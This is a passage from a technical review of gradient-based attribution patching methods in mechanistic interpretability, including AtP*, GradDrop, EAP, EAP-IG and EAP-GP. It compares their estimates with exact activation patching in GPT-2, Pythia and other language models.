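| all 144 heads | 3.68 |

Removing every head reduced performance less than removing the circuit alone, and this was true for 860 of the 1,000 pairs individually. The other 118 heads improve performance when the circuit is intact but push the output towards the wrong name when it is removed. Patching them as well recovers 1.08 of the loss.

The effects of individual heads do not add up to the effect of patching them together. The noising effects of the 26 circuit heads, measured one at a time, sum to 5.66, but patching all 26 together has an effect of 4.75. The sum can also be too small. On the task about the years of a war, patching the second or third of four early MLP layers (MLP1 or MLP2) alone lowered the score by 0.374 or 0.517 respectively, but patching both lowered it by 1.107. Each layer partly compensates when the other is patched, so measuring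 them separately understates their joint effect. Adding up single-component estimates would produce the same mismatches even if every estimate were exact.

### Which exact effect should an estimate match?

An estimate can match one exact effect and completely miss the other. For example, suppose the score is the product bm, where m is the component's activation and b is the state of the bypass. The contrast prompt gives b = 0 and m = 0, and the clean prompt gives b = 2 and m = 1.

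- Noising changes m from 1 to 0 while b stays at 2, so the score falls by 2. The slope in the clean run is 2, and the estimate is exact.
- Denoising changes m from 0 to 1 while b stays at 0, so the score doesn't change. The slope in the contrast run is 0, and again the estimate is exact.

A researcher who checked the clean-run gradient against denoising would report a false positive, and one who checked the contrast-run gradient against noising would report a false negative for the same component. Neither result would measure the accuracy of the linear approximation, which has no error here.

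The example also shows why a large interaction does not imply a large gradient error. The interaction depends on the score's mixed second derivative, which measures how the slope for the component changes as the bypass changes. The leading error of the gradient estimate depends on the second derivative with respect to the component, which measures how that slope changes as the component changes. In the product bm, the mixed derivative is 1 and the second derivative with respect to the component is 0.

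The right target for testing attribution patching is therefore the exact effect in the same direction (noising or denoising), on the same prompts and with the same score. On the task above, an estimate near zero for L4H11 would be correct for denoising but a serious false negative for noising. The choice matters in practice because L4H11 was Zhang and Wang's example of a badly underestimated head.

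Deciding what to measure when looking for important components is harder. Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair seldom ruins a search for circuits, because a few components usually have far larger effects than the rest and stay near the top even after self-repair substantially reduces those effects. This is reasonable for a head that loses 70% of its effect, but less reassuring for heads near the cutoff or where repair is almost complete. McGrath and colleagues raise a more basic problem. If one layer produces the answer in the intact model and another would produce it after the first is ablated, the first layer's total effect doesn't describe what it did in the intact model.

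Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend measuring the interaction and using it as information about a component's role. Choosing more similar prompts to remove the interaction can also hide relevant components. With swapped names, noising and denoising nearly agree, but L5H5 and the three other heads of its type drop out of the top 26 under noising. This happens because both prompts repeat a name, so comparing them no longer tests how the model detects the repetition.

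Measuring both directions exactly takes two patched runs per component and prompt pair. With gradients, a second backward pass, from the contrast run, would estimate denoising effects for all components at once. Comparing the two sets of estimates might point to heads such as L9H9 and L5H5 with little extra compute. But the estimates could also differ because of curvature along the patch. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used only exact patching, so their results don't show how well such a comparison would work.

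## Tests against exact patching in the Pythia models

Kramár and colleagues claimed in a March 2024 study that near-cancellation hides important components. They tested attribution patching against exact patching in four Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

The tests covered two sets of components. One contains every MLP neuron at every token position, and the other contains the query, key, value and output of every attention head at every position. The neuron patches replaced the value after the activation function. A neuron's own GELU comes before the patch, so all of the error arises in later computation.

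Exact patching of every component takes a lot of compute, so the study covers only a few prompts. The score is always the negative log probability of the clean prompt's answer.

| Prompts | Clean prompt | Contrast prompt |
|---|---|---|
| City pair | Barcelona, with "Spain" as the answer | Beijing |
| Name pair | "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", with "Jessica" as the answer | "Ashley" in place of the second "Michael" |
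| Random pair | "Her biggest worry was the festival might suffer and people might erroneously", with "think" as the answer | an unrelated text of the same length |
| 120 name pairs | the same kind of sentence, with six names in all combinations | a third name in place of the repeated one |
| 100 article pairs | a request for an object that takes "a", such as a boat | an object that takes "an", such as an apple |

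The random pair is a harder test because its two texts have nothing in common, so a patch changes much more than one fact. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on it than on the matched pairs.

Kramár and colleagues judge a ranking by the number of forward passes it takes to find the components with the largest exact effects, including the passes used to compute the estimates. Suppose a ranking places nine of the true top ten among its first 20 entries and the tenth at position 5,000. Finding the nine takes at most 20 exact patches, but finding all ten takes 5,000, whereas a perfect ranking would need only ten. One false negative can therefore account for almost all of the forward passes.

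The researchers compared attribution patching with several ways of searching by exact patching alone, which included patching components one by one in random order, patching them in blocks and then opening the blocks with the largest effects, and patching random subsets. Attribution patching found the important components with less computation than any of these. Adding two corrections, which together give a method called AtP*, reduced the computation further. When the researchers asked for only 90% of the top components, they found that AtP* still missed only a small minority.

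### Recomputing the softmax

In Pythia-12B on the city pair, the ordinary estimates ranked many important attention components far too low, especially queries and keys. In many of these cases, patching the component greatly changed an attention weight, as expected if saturation caused the low rankings.

The correction for a query recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what follows. It combines the query from the contrast prompt with the keys from the clean prompt and applies the softmax, which gives the patched weights p′. If p are the clean weights and g_k is the derivative of the score with respect to the weight on position k, the corrected estimate is

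Î = Σ (p′_k − p_k) · g_k, summed over all positions k.

A head's output is linear in its attention weights, so the corrected estimate gives the exact change in that output. For the saturated head in the earlier example, it uses the true fall in the attention weight, 0.748, while the ordinary estimate uses 0.008.

Correcting keys takes more computation than correcting queries because each key affects the attention weights for queries at its own position and every later one. The correction adds up the effects over all these queries. For a prompt of T tokens, recomputing every weight for every combination of key and query would take on the order of T³ operations. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to the order of T², the same as ordinary attention, by using the fact that patching one key changes only one logit for each query. After the softmax, the weights on the other positions therefore keep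 their proportions. If the weight on the patched position changes from p to p′, every other weight is multiplied by (1 − p′)/(1 − p). Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

This correction produced most of the improvement for attention components on the city pair. It doesn't help with the attention self-repair that Edin and colleagues describe, because the exact effect of changing one weight is also small there.

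Zhang and Wang argue that AtP* corrects only local curvature and leaves the error from the rest of the network uncorrected. This fairly describes the softmax correction, which still linearizes everything after the attention weights. It fits the other half of AtP* less well, which changes how the gradient passes through later layers.

### GradDrop

If a component's paths nearly cancel in the gradient, removing some of them can show how large the others are. GradDrop does this one layer at a time:

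1. Choose a layer and run the backward pass with the gradient through that layer's output set to zero at every position. This is equivalent to holding the layer's output at its clean value.
2. Multiply the altered gradient by each component's change in activation, as in ordinary attribution patching, and take the absolute value.
3. Repeat for all L layers, add up the results for each component and divide by L − 1.

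Writing Î_ℓ for the estimate with layer ℓ dropped, the result is

GradDrop = (1/(L − 1)) · Σ |Î_ℓ|.

This is the average over L layers, scaled by L/(L − 1). The scaling is needed because dropping the component's own layer blocks its entire effect and always gives zero. Dropping an earlier layer, or a later one that the component's effect doesn't pass through, leaves the estimate unchanged.

GradDrop needs L extra backward passes. Any two of these passes are identical down to the higher of their two dropped layers, so reusing the shared computation reduces the total to the equivalent of (L + 1)/2 passes. In a model with 36 layers, like Pythia-12B, that is 18.5 backward passes, or about 37 forward passes if a backward pass counts as two. This is little compute if it saves thousands of exact patches, but for a researcher who wants only the top few components, GradDrop may take more compute than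 the search itself. GradDrop therefore scores worse than the softmax correction alone on the study's summary measure, which gives equal weight to finding one to ten components, ten to a hundred, and so on.

### Three requirements

Kramár and colleagues set three requirements for GradDrop and argue that it should usually meet them. Let Î be the ordinary estimate and k the number of later layers that a component's effect depends on.

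*GradDrop should not be much smaller than the ordinary estimate*, because that would create new false negatives. Dropping any of the L − k − 1 layers that don't matter to the component returns Î unchanged, so

GradDrop ≥ (L − k − 1)/(L − 1) · |Î|.

In a 36-layer model, GradDrop keeps at least 86% of the ordinary estimate when a component's effect depends on k = 5 later layers. For a component in an early layer whose effect depends on 30 later layers, the guaranteed share falls to 14%. The guarantee therefore depends on k being small, an assumption that Kramár and colleagues base on Veit and colleagues' work on image-recognition networks.

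*GradDrop should not usually be much larger*, because the resulting false positives would delay the search. An estimate can grow only if some path contributions have opposite signs. The study's upper limit on GradDrop implies that growth by a factor of r requires an exposure (the sum of the absolute path contributions divided by the absolute total) of at least 1 + (r − 1)(L − 1)/k, where L is the number of layers. For a threefold increase with L = 36 and k = 5, the exposure must be at least 15. The study's rougher formula gives 21.

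*GradDrop should be much larger when near-cancellation has made the ordinary estimate too small.* Let D̂ be the gradient estimate of the direct effect. The paths through layer ℓ contribute Î − Î_ℓ to the ordinary estimate. If every indirect path crosses only one layer, these contributions add up to the whole estimated indirect effect, Î − D̂, so their absolute values add up to at least |Î − D̂|. When paths can cross several layers, the sum of the absolute values may be larger or smaller. Let α be that sum divided by |Î − D̂|. From this it follows that

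GradDrop ≥ [α|D̂| + (L − 2k − 1 − α)|Î|] / (L − 1),

which is larger than |Î| whenever

α|D̂| > (2k + α)|Î|.

With α = 1 and k = 10, GradDrop is sure to raise the ordinary estimate only if the estimated direct effect is more than 21 times that estimate. Suppose a neuron's direct effect is 5.35 times its true total effect and the gradient estimates the direct effect correctly. The condition is then met whenever the ordinary estimate is below about a quarter of the true total, which includes every severe miss.

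The weak point is α, which Kramár and colleagues consider unlikely, but possible, to be very small. This would happen, for example, if either of two later layers could erase the component's whole contribution without the other. Dropping one layer would still leave the other to erase the contribution, so the estimate would stay near zero and α would be close to zero. Later layers sometimes take over from each other, as the Hydra effect shows, so this could happen in real models, but we don't know how often.

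GradDrop also can't detect opposing routes through the same layer if the component has no direct effect, because dropping that layer removes them together. For example, two heads in one later layer might read a neuron at an earlier position and push the score in opposite directions.

### The size of the GradDrop estimate

In the worked GELU example, where one later neuron opposes a direct effect of 1.085, the true total was 0.0435 and the ordinary estimate −0.0002. In a model with 36 layers, GradDrop combines three kinds of result:

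- dropping the component's own layer gives 0
- dropping the later neuron's layer leaves only the direct effect, 1.085
- dropping any of the other 34 layers gives 0.0002

Their sum divided by 35 is about 0.031. This is much closer to the true total, and it would return the component to roughly its right place in the ranking. But the agreement in size is a coincidence, because the result depends on how many other layers the model has:

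| Layers in the model | True total | GradDrop |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.044 | 0.099 |
| 24 | 0.044 | 0.047 |
| 36 | 0.044 | 0.031 |
| 80 | 0.044 | 0.014 |

The additional layers in this example do nothing except change the number by which GradDrop divides the direct effect. A large GradDrop value is therefore a sign that a component may be important, but an exact patch is needed to measure how important it is. The later corrections by Zhang and Wang and by Zhang and colleagues are meant to make the size of the estimate more accurate.

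GradDrop can also raise an estimate that was already too high. In the version of the example that moves the activation from 1.5 to 2.5, the true total is 0.0003 and the ordinary estimate has a size of 0.042. In a 36-layer model, GradDrop increases the size of the estimate to 0.072. GradDrop responds to opposing paths whether or not the gradient is wrong on them.

### Did the missed neurons have cancelling effects?

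In Pythia-12B on the city pair, GradDrop greatly improved the ranking of the largest false negatives among neurons. The three most serious false negatives it fixed had the direct effect ratios discussed earlier (5.35, 12.2 and 0). Kramár and colleagues calculated these ratios to check whether cancellation had caused the errors.

The first two ratios are good evidence of strong opposition, since a direct effect can exceed the total only if the rest of the total effect opposes it. They are weaker evidence that the opposition caused the misses. Kramár and colleagues don't report how many neurons with similar ratios received accurate estimates. They also calculated the ratios for misses that GradDrop had repaired, and GradDrop works best on neurons with strong opposition, so misses with another cause would be less likely to appear in the sample.

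GradDrop repaired the third neuron's ranking, even though this neuron had no direct effect to cancel and the inequality above gives no guarantee in that case. If all of a neuron's estimated paths had the same sign, dropping a layer could never increase the estimate, so GradDrop could not exceed the ordinary estimate. The neuron's rank improved so much that its estimate almost certainly grew, which would require some of its indirect paths to have opposite signs in the gradient.

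That doesn't show that they opposed each other equally strongly in the real model. Suppose the exact effects along two indirect routes are 1 and −0.3, but the gradient estimates are 1 and −1. The estimated total is then zero, and GradDrop raises it. The cause would be one large error on the second route, perhaps from a strongly curved function, rather than a small error magnified by near-cancellation. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to measure the exact effect along each route and compare it with the gradient estimate.

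A sound argument and two neurons that fit it well support the claim that near-cancellation causes false negatives. The wider experiments support GradDrop as a remedy because it either reduced the number of false negatives or left it unchanged, though it requires extra computation up front. These experiments don't show what share of all false negatives comes from near-cancellation.

### Averaging over prompts

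GradDrop helped less on the 120 name pairs and the 100 article pairs than on single pairs. Kramár and colleagues attribute this to near-cancellation being sensitive to the prompt. When the estimate misses an effect on one prompt, averaging the absolute estimates over several prompts recovers much of it even without GradDrop, as the worked example showed.

The compute GradDrop requires also grows with the number of prompts. With 36 layers and 120 prompt pairs, it takes 4,320 additional backward passes without reuse, while ordinary attribution patching takes 120 in total. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend leaving GradDrop out when averaging over many prompts.

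Averaging over prompts can hide some components even if every estimate is exact. In a few cases, Kramár and colleagues saw components that had a large effect on a single clean prompt, for example because they responded only to one particular name, but a small effect on average. Overlooking such a component counts as a miss if the researcher wants to explain every individual answer, but not if the aim is to explain the general behaviour.

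### Cancellation across token positions

Effects with opposite signs can also cancel when a researcher adds up scores over the positions of one prompt. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that circuit-finding programs commonly do this, giving each edge (a connection between two components) one score for the whole prompt. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another then appears unimportant.

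They measured how much this matters in GPT-2 Small on sentences like the one about John and Mary. For one ranking, they added up the absolute scores over all positions and examples. For the other, they added up the signed scores over positions before taking absolute values. As a control, they ran the same method on different subsets of the data.

| Edges compared | Share that differs between methods | Share that differs in the control |
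|---|---|---|
| top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% |
| top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% |
| top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% |

Signs therefore affect the ranking well beyond the variation from sampling, especially at the top. But this is a different problem from near-cancellation in a component's total effect. The signed sum is the correct first-order estimate of the effect of patching the edge at all positions together. If the real effects at those positions offset each other, the joint patch has little effect. The small sum is misleading only to a researcher who wants to know whether the edge matters at any single position.

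Haklay and colleagues propose a method that scores each edge separately at each position. It also scores connections between positions, which run through the queries, keys and values of attention heads. To score these connections, it computes the head's patched output exactly and multiplies the change by the gradient at that output, much like the softmax correction in AtP*. On a task about the years of a war, the circuits it found had far fewer edges than circuits found without positions and preserved the model's behaviour about as well.

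Prompts of different lengths don't have matching positions, so Haklay and colleagues used a language model to divide each prompt into labelled spans, such as the subject of the sentence. Their formula sums signed scores within each span and averages them over examples, so effects with opposite signs can still offset each other within a span or between prompts.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives a smaller estimate of the loss. In five models, on prompts that repeat a sequence of tokens, adding signed scores over positions cancelled 7–13% of the total absolute score. The position where the model makes its prediction held 64–74% of the absolute score, which limits how much the other positions can offset. The two results are compatible, because an overall loss of about 10% could mean that most edges lose very little while a few lose almost everything. Those few would then change places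 in a ranking.

### A limit on what the search has missed

Even with both corrections, a search may miss an important component. Kramár and colleagues therefore developed a test that patches many components at once to put an upper limit on the effect of any component outside the top of the ranking.

In each run, every component has the same small probability p of being in the patched set. The tests used p values of 0.01 and 0.03. After many runs, the researcher compares the average change in the score when a given component was in the set with the average when it wasn't. The difference estimates that component's effect, and the same runs provide an estimate for every component.

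The researcher then chooses a threshold θ and tests whether the data rule out an effect of θ or more for each component outside the top of the ranking. To do this, the researcher uses Welch's t-test, which compares two averages, with the null hypothesis that the component's effect is at least θ. The limit is the smallest θ for which the test rejects this hypothesis for every remaining component at the chosen level of confidence.

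For example, suppose p is 0.03, there are 10,000 runs and the score changes have a standard deviation of 0.5. Each component is patched in about 300 runs, so the standard error of its estimated effect is about 0.03. If a component's estimated effect is 0.02, the test can rule out a true effect above about 0.09 with 99% confidence.

The limit for the whole model is higher because it depends on the component with the least favourable result. Among a million components with no effect, chance would probably give at least one of them an estimate nearly five standard errors from zero. The overall limit would then be about 0.21, and four times as many runs would halve it.

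Kramár and colleagues applied this test in Pythia-12B to all components outside the 1,024 that AtP* ranked highest. On a single prompt pair where AtP* had missed a large component, the limit approached the size of that component's effect fairly early. On a set of prompt pairs where AtP* had missed no large component, the limit kept falling as they added runs. The test takes relatively little compute for sets of prompts, because each run can use a different pair and the total number of runs doesn't have to grow with the size of the set.

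The limit is reliable only if effects roughly add up when many components are patched together. Under a simple model with interactions between pairs of components, the estimate is off by p times the sum of the component's interactions with all others. If a component has an effect of 0.1 and interactions that sum to −5, then with p = 0.01 its estimated effect is only 0.05. This bias could matter, because heads interact with each other in GPT-2, as do MLP layers, and adding runs wouldn't correct it. A smaller p would reduce the bias, but each component would then be in fewer of the patched sets.

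### Recommendations and their limits

Kramár and colleagues recommend different versions for different uses:

| Prompts | Components | Recommended estimate |
|---|---|---|
| one pair | attention components or neurons | AtP* with both corrections |
| many pairs | attention components | softmax correction only |
| many pairs | neurons | ordinary attribution patching |

They are less sure that gradients will work for whole layers and suggest exact patching there, which is practical because a model has few layers. They advise running the sampling test when missing a component would matter, and checking the top-ranked components with exact patching unless false positives are harmless.

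These recommendations concern the ranking of components. Kramár and colleagues did not test how closely the estimates match the size of the exact effects, and they did not compare the components they found with circuits that other researchers had found by hand. On name sentences in Pythia-12B, the choice among several output scores made little difference when they patched by noising. When they measured exact effects by denoising on the 120 name pairs, AtP* did notably worse, and they had no satisfactory explanation for this. Its good results for noising therefore may not carry over to studies that use denoising.

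*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) later compared AtP* with ordinary attribution patching on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark and found little difference. Their scores differed by at most 0.02 in the eight settings with results for both. For GPT-2 on the name sentences, for example, ordinary attribution patching scored 0.28 and AtP* scored 0.30. This is consistent with the Pythia results, because the benchmark ranks components over many prompts, where GradDrop helps least, and tests them by removing many at once. Correcting the estimates for a few neurons on one prompt pair could have almost no effect on such a score.

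Kramár and colleagues thought their results would probably transfer to other language models but could not rule out different behaviour. Evidence from other models is mixed. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which studies models from a two-layer transformer up to Pythia-70M, reports that estimates and exact effects were negatively correlated once training had converged. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested attribution patching on two models that control robots. In GR00T N1.7, the correlation with exact patching was 0.946. In π0.5, the estimates were increasingly too small in later layers, and for one kind of input change the largest positive estimate occurred where the exact effect was negative. That study patched layers, for which Kramár and colleagues had already doubted that gradients would be accurate, so it provides little evidence about neurons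 or single heads.

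## Edge estimates and averaging gradients along the patch

GradDrop looks for cancellation by removing later layers one at a time. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead separates a component's effects by destination. It scores each edge, which is a connection from one component's output to another's input. Syed, Rager and Conmy developed EAP as a fast way to find circuits (*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, 2023).

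To patch the edge from u to v exactly, a researcher gives v the input it would receive if u had its output from the contrast prompt. Every other component still receives u's clean output, and everything after v recomputes as usual. This takes one forward pass per edge, and GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges. The gradient estimate is

Î(u→v) = (a′_u − a_u) · ∇_v S,

the change in u's output times the gradient of the score with respect to v's input. That input is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, so a small change in any one of them affects v exactly as the same change in the sum would. One gradient at v therefore serves every edge into v, and two forward passes and one backward pass cover the whole model.

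### What edges reveal about cancellation

By the chain rule, the scores of all edges leaving u, including the edge directly to the model's output, add up to u's ordinary attribution patching estimate. A component's estimate can therefore be near zero because large edge scores cancel. In the worked GELU example, the component's estimate is −0.0002, but its two edges score 1.085 and −1.085. A search that ranks edges by absolute score would find both edges.

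*Beyond Patching* (2026) describes adding up the absolute values of the edge scores to get a component score without losing this information. The component in the example then scores 2.17. Like a large GradDrop value, this is only a sign that the component may matter. If the activation starts at 1.5 instead of 2, the score rises to 2.21, although the true total effect falls from 0.0435 to 0.0003.

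Edge scores are still subject to two kinds of error. The first is linearization error on the edge itself. For example, the estimate for an edge into the query of a head with a saturated softmax can still be close to zero. The second is cancellation between paths downstream of the edge. Suppose u feeds a component v that copies its input, and v has the same two opposing routes as the component in the GELU example. The edge from u to v scores −0.0002, but its true effect is 0.0435. The cancellation is visible at the edges leaving v, but a search that works backward from the output would include v and then miss the edge from u to v.

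### The 2023 test

Syed and colleagues compared their estimates with exact edge patching on one task, completing the documentation of a Python function. The model was a transformer with four attention layers and no MLPs, so GELU caused none of the error. The estimates explained little of the variation in the exact effects (R² = 0.27), and the fitted line had a slope of 0.531. Syed and colleagues took the slope to mean that the estimates were about twice as large as the exact effects.

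The slope doesn't support that reading, because its low value reflects the weak correlation. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope is the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation here is √0.27, or about 0.52, so a slope of 0.531 means that the estimates and the exact effects varied by almost the same amount.

The evidence of overestimation is better for a few single edges. For the edge with the largest estimate, the researchers moved the activation gradually from its clean value to its contrast value. The logit difference rose steeply at first and then levelled off, so the tangent at the clean run overshot the final value. Two other outliers behaved similarly. All three edges started at the token embeddings, and the researchers suspect that blends of two embeddings are unnatural inputs to the model. Overestimates like these produce false positives,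 and the study did not count false negatives.

Despite the weak correlation, the method recovered circuits found by hand about as well as a much slower search by exact patching. But recovering most of a known circuit is a weak test. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) found the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the known circuit for the John and Mary sentences. When they patched every edge outside it, the model lost all of its performance on the task.

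### Averaging the slope

The total effect of a patch is the average slope of the score along it:

I(n) = f(1) − f(0) = ∫₀¹ f′(t) dt, with f′(t) = (a′ − a) · ∇S(a + t(a′ − a)).

Attribution patching uses only the slope at t = 0. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017 for measuring the importance of input features, averages the slope at several points. As the number of points grows, the average approaches the exact effect, whether the error at the clean run came from saturation or mild curvature.

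With only a few points, the result depends on where they lie. For the worked GELU example:

| Where the gradient is taken | Estimated total effect |
|---|---|
| clean end, t = 0 | −0.0002 |
| t = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.036 |
| both ends | 0.036 |
| midpoint, t = 0.5 | 0.047 |
| both ends and the midpoint, which counts four times | 0.0437 |
| exact | 0.0435 |

A single gradient at the midpoint is more accurate here than the average of five gradients taken from the clean end onwards, because the slope rises along the patch and those five points fall more heavily where it is low. The remaining error is still magnified, because the contributions to the total nearly cancel. The midpoint slope of the opposing neuron is only 0.4% too small, but the estimated total is 9% too large.

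Saturated functions need gradients at more points. For the saturated attention head whose weight falls by 0.748, the gradient at the midpoint gives an estimate of −0.39, and averaging the gradients at the five points in the table gives −0.58.

### Moving one component or all of them

The integral equals a component's own total effect only if the path changes that component while everything before and beside it keeps its clean value. Each point on the path then needs its own forward and backward pass for every component. This saves no compute, because activation patching measures the effect exactly with one forward pass. Practical methods use the same intermediate runs for many components, which changes what the average converges to.

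Hanna and colleagues do this in EAP-IG, their combination of edge attribution patching and integrated gradients. They blend the token embeddings of the two prompts, run the model on K blends and average the gradients:

Î(u→v) = (a′_u − a_u) · (1/K) Σ ∇_v S(e′ + (k/K)(e − e′)), for k = 1 to K.

Here e and e′ are the embeddings of the clean and contrast prompts. With K = 1 the only run is the clean one, so the formula reduces to EAP. With larger K, all the model's activations in the other runs differ from their clean values, and they usually don't change along straight lines.

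In the earlier example, where the score is bm, moving the component's activation m from 1 to 0 lowers the score by 2, and ordinary attribution patching estimates this exactly. If the state of the bypass, b, falls from 2 to 0 at the same time, the slope with respect to m also falls steadily from 2 to 0. The average slope is 1, so the estimate approaches −1, and using more points doesn't bring it to −2. This limit is halfway between the patch's effect when b has its clean value (−2) and its effect when b has its contrast value (0).

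So EAP-IG can reduce the error from curvature while adding an error from interactions. The added error should be small for closely matched prompts, because their interactions are usually small.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses features as components. These are directions in activation space that a separately trained network, a sparse autoencoder, uses to describe the model's activations. As a compromise, the paper interpolates the activations themselves at ten points and processes together only features that don't depend on each other, so the compute grows with the depth of the model. The stated compute implies that all features in one layer share the same runs. Earlier layers then stay at their clean values, but a feature's estimate still includes part of its interactions with other features in its layer.

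In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues found ordinary attribution patching accurate for most features. It underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where averaging gradients along the patch made the estimates much more accurate. Nanda had also found the first MLP layer difficult in GPT-2 Small. Effects from these early components pass through every later layer, so either near-cancellation or an accumulation of ordinary errors could explain the pattern.

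### What EAP-IG corrects

Hanna and colleagues illustrate the purpose of EAP-IG with a score that is flat at the clean activation but changes further along the patch. They tested it with five points on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. They scored all edges with each method, then used a search to build circuits of different sizes from the scores. They measured each circuit's faithfulness, which is how much of the model's performance remains after patching every edge outside the circuit. A faithfulness of 1 means all of the performance remains, and 0 means performance is no better than on the contrast prompts.

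| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| subject-verb agreement | EAP circuits useless below 1,000 edges; EAP-IG far better |
| naming a word's category | EAP-IG much better than EAP |
| country of a capital city | EAP-IG ahead by at least 0.2 |
| end year of a war | EAP-IG ahead by about 0.1 in small circuits |
| John and Mary | both level off near 0.6; exact edge scores exceed 0.8 |
| gender bias | both behind exact edge scores in circuits of up to 500 edges |

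In the failure on subject-verb agreement, EAP produced a clear false negative by scoring the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer too low. A faithful circuit needs this edge, and EAP-IG and exact patching both ranked it highly.

EAP-IG's estimates had a correlation above 0.8 with the exact edge effects on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. But the total error was about the same for both methods, and EAP's ranking of all edges was closer to the exact ranking. EAP-IG's ranking was generally closer only among roughly the top 50 edges. Correlation depends mostly on the largest values, so these results are consistent if averaging corrects some of the most important edges and does little for the rest. Such a correction is useful in a search, but EAP-IG is still not a generally accurate estimate of exact effects.

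Some researchers measure how far a patch moves the model's whole output distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the clean distribution. EAP fails completely with this score. The divergence is zero in the clean run and can't be negative, so the clean run is a minimum and every gradient there is zero. EAP-IG still works because its blended inputs move the model away from the minimum.

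### Endpoint and midpoint gradients

At Nanda's suggestion, Hanna and colleagues also tried averaging just two gradients, one from the clean run and one from the contrast run. EAP-IG with five points beat this two-gradient average on only one of the six tasks, subject-verb agreement. Most of EAP-IG's benefit may therefore come from including gradients far from the clean run rather than from approximating the integral closely.

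In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) worked out how endpoint and midpoint errors are related in a special case. They patch the entire residual stream after the last layer at the final position. Every difference between the two prompts reaches the output through this vector, so patching it has exactly the same effect as changing the prompt. Their test sets also include each pair a second time with the clean and contrast prompts swapped.

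The ordinary estimate takes its gradient at one end of the patch for a pair and at the other end for its reverse. Averaged over both, it equals the mean of the two endpoint slopes, and the curvature error drops out. If g(t) is the score along the straight line between the two vectors, the leading errors are

- endpoint average: g‴/12
- midpoint gradient: −g‴/24

The midpoint error should therefore be half as large as the endpoint-average error and have the opposite sign. Tanyel and Ayvaz checked this in thirteen models. The signs were opposite in 880 of the 882 combinations of model and task where both errors were non-zero, and the median ratio of midpoint error to endpoint-average error was −0.52. In the GELU example, the endpoint-average error is −0.0071 and the midpoint error is +0.0038, a ratio of −0.54. Adding the endpoint average to twice the midpoint estimate and dividing by three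 removes most of both errors, which is why the last estimate in the table above is so close.

This relation does not carry over to a single head or neuron. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove it only for a set of activations that carries the prompt's whole effect. For one component, the gradient from the contrast run is that of a different function, because all the other components also have their contrast values in that run. In the example with the score bm, averaging the two endpoint estimates gives −1, the same wrong value that EAP-IG approaches.

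### A path that avoids flat regions

In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that the straight path makes scores unreliable because it includes points in saturated regions, where the gradient is close to zero. For one edge in GPT-2 on a John and Mary sentence, these regions were the first and last fifth of the path. Their method, EAP-GP, starts at the clean activation and repeatedly steps in the direction that brings the model's output closest to its output under the patch. It averages the gradients at the points it visits and multiplies the average by a′ − a.

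The average is inaccurate when too few points fall in the steep part of the path. Flat regions don't cause errors in themselves, because the score hardly changes there and the average should include slopes near zero. If an attention weight falls from 0.999 to 0.001, both ends of the path are flat, but the five points used above still give −0.97 for a true change of −0.998.

The new path also loses the guarantee behind integrated gradients. On a bent path, the exact change in the score is the sum of each gradient times the step taken at that point, but EAP-GP multiplies the average gradient by the straight-line change. For the score x²y and a patch from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the true change is 1. If the path raises x first and then y, EAP-GP's calculation gives 7/6, even with infinitely many points.

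The circuits it finds are nevertheless more faithful. In GPT-2 Small, with 2.5% of edges kept:

| Method | John and Mary | End year of a war | Time for John and Mary |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 96.3% | 13 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 97.6% | 50 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 233 s |

After the large gain on the John and Mary sentences, EAP-GP's circuits perform about as well as circuits built from exact edge scores did in Hanna and colleagues' test. But, as with GIM, better circuits don't show that the scores of single edges are closer to their exact effects.

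On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, the best method that averages gradients scored well above ordinary gradients but below GIM. This result supports averaging as a way to find circuits, but it does not show how accurately averaging estimates the total effect of one component.

### Circuits that change with the data

EAP-IG can find noticeably different circuits when researchers draw a new sample of prompts for the same task, and gradient error isn't necessarily the cause. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that edge scores vary from input to input even with exact patching, in GPT-2 Small on the John and Mary sentences and the task about the years of a war. Circuit searches average these scores over a limited sample and keep only the edges above some cutoff, so small fluctuations near the cutoff change which edges belong to the circuit. The study's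 stability measures count all edges equally, so the most important edges may be more stable than the overall figures suggest.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that some of the variation in discovered circuits comes from mixing sentence templates, because different templates activate different circuits. It separated the templates and compared EAP-IG with an alternative, CEAP, in four models. It measured stability by taking two circuits found from resampled data and dividing the number of edges they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. CEAP's circuits were at least as stable as EAP-IG's and about as faithful.

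However, stable results can still be inaccurate. These gradient errors tend to keep their sign and size across prompts, so they can put a component in the same wrong place in every sample.

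## Second-order and measured corrections

Integrated gradients reduce the error of attribution patching by taking slopes at more points along the patch. In June 2026, Zhang and Wang published a correction that instead computes the curvature at the clean run, which gives the leading term that the ordinary estimate omits. An October study by Zhang and colleagues, with two of the same authors, patches a few components exactly and uses the errors in their estimates to correct the estimates for the others.

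### The curvature term and the remainder

Let f(t) again be the score when a fraction t of the patch is in place. The error of the ordinary estimate is

E = f(1) − f(0) − f′(0) = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) f″(t) dt.

Curvature near the start of the patch gets more weight because it changes the slope over all the distance that remains. If the curvature stayed at its clean value, the integral would be ½f″(0). The error therefore has two parts:

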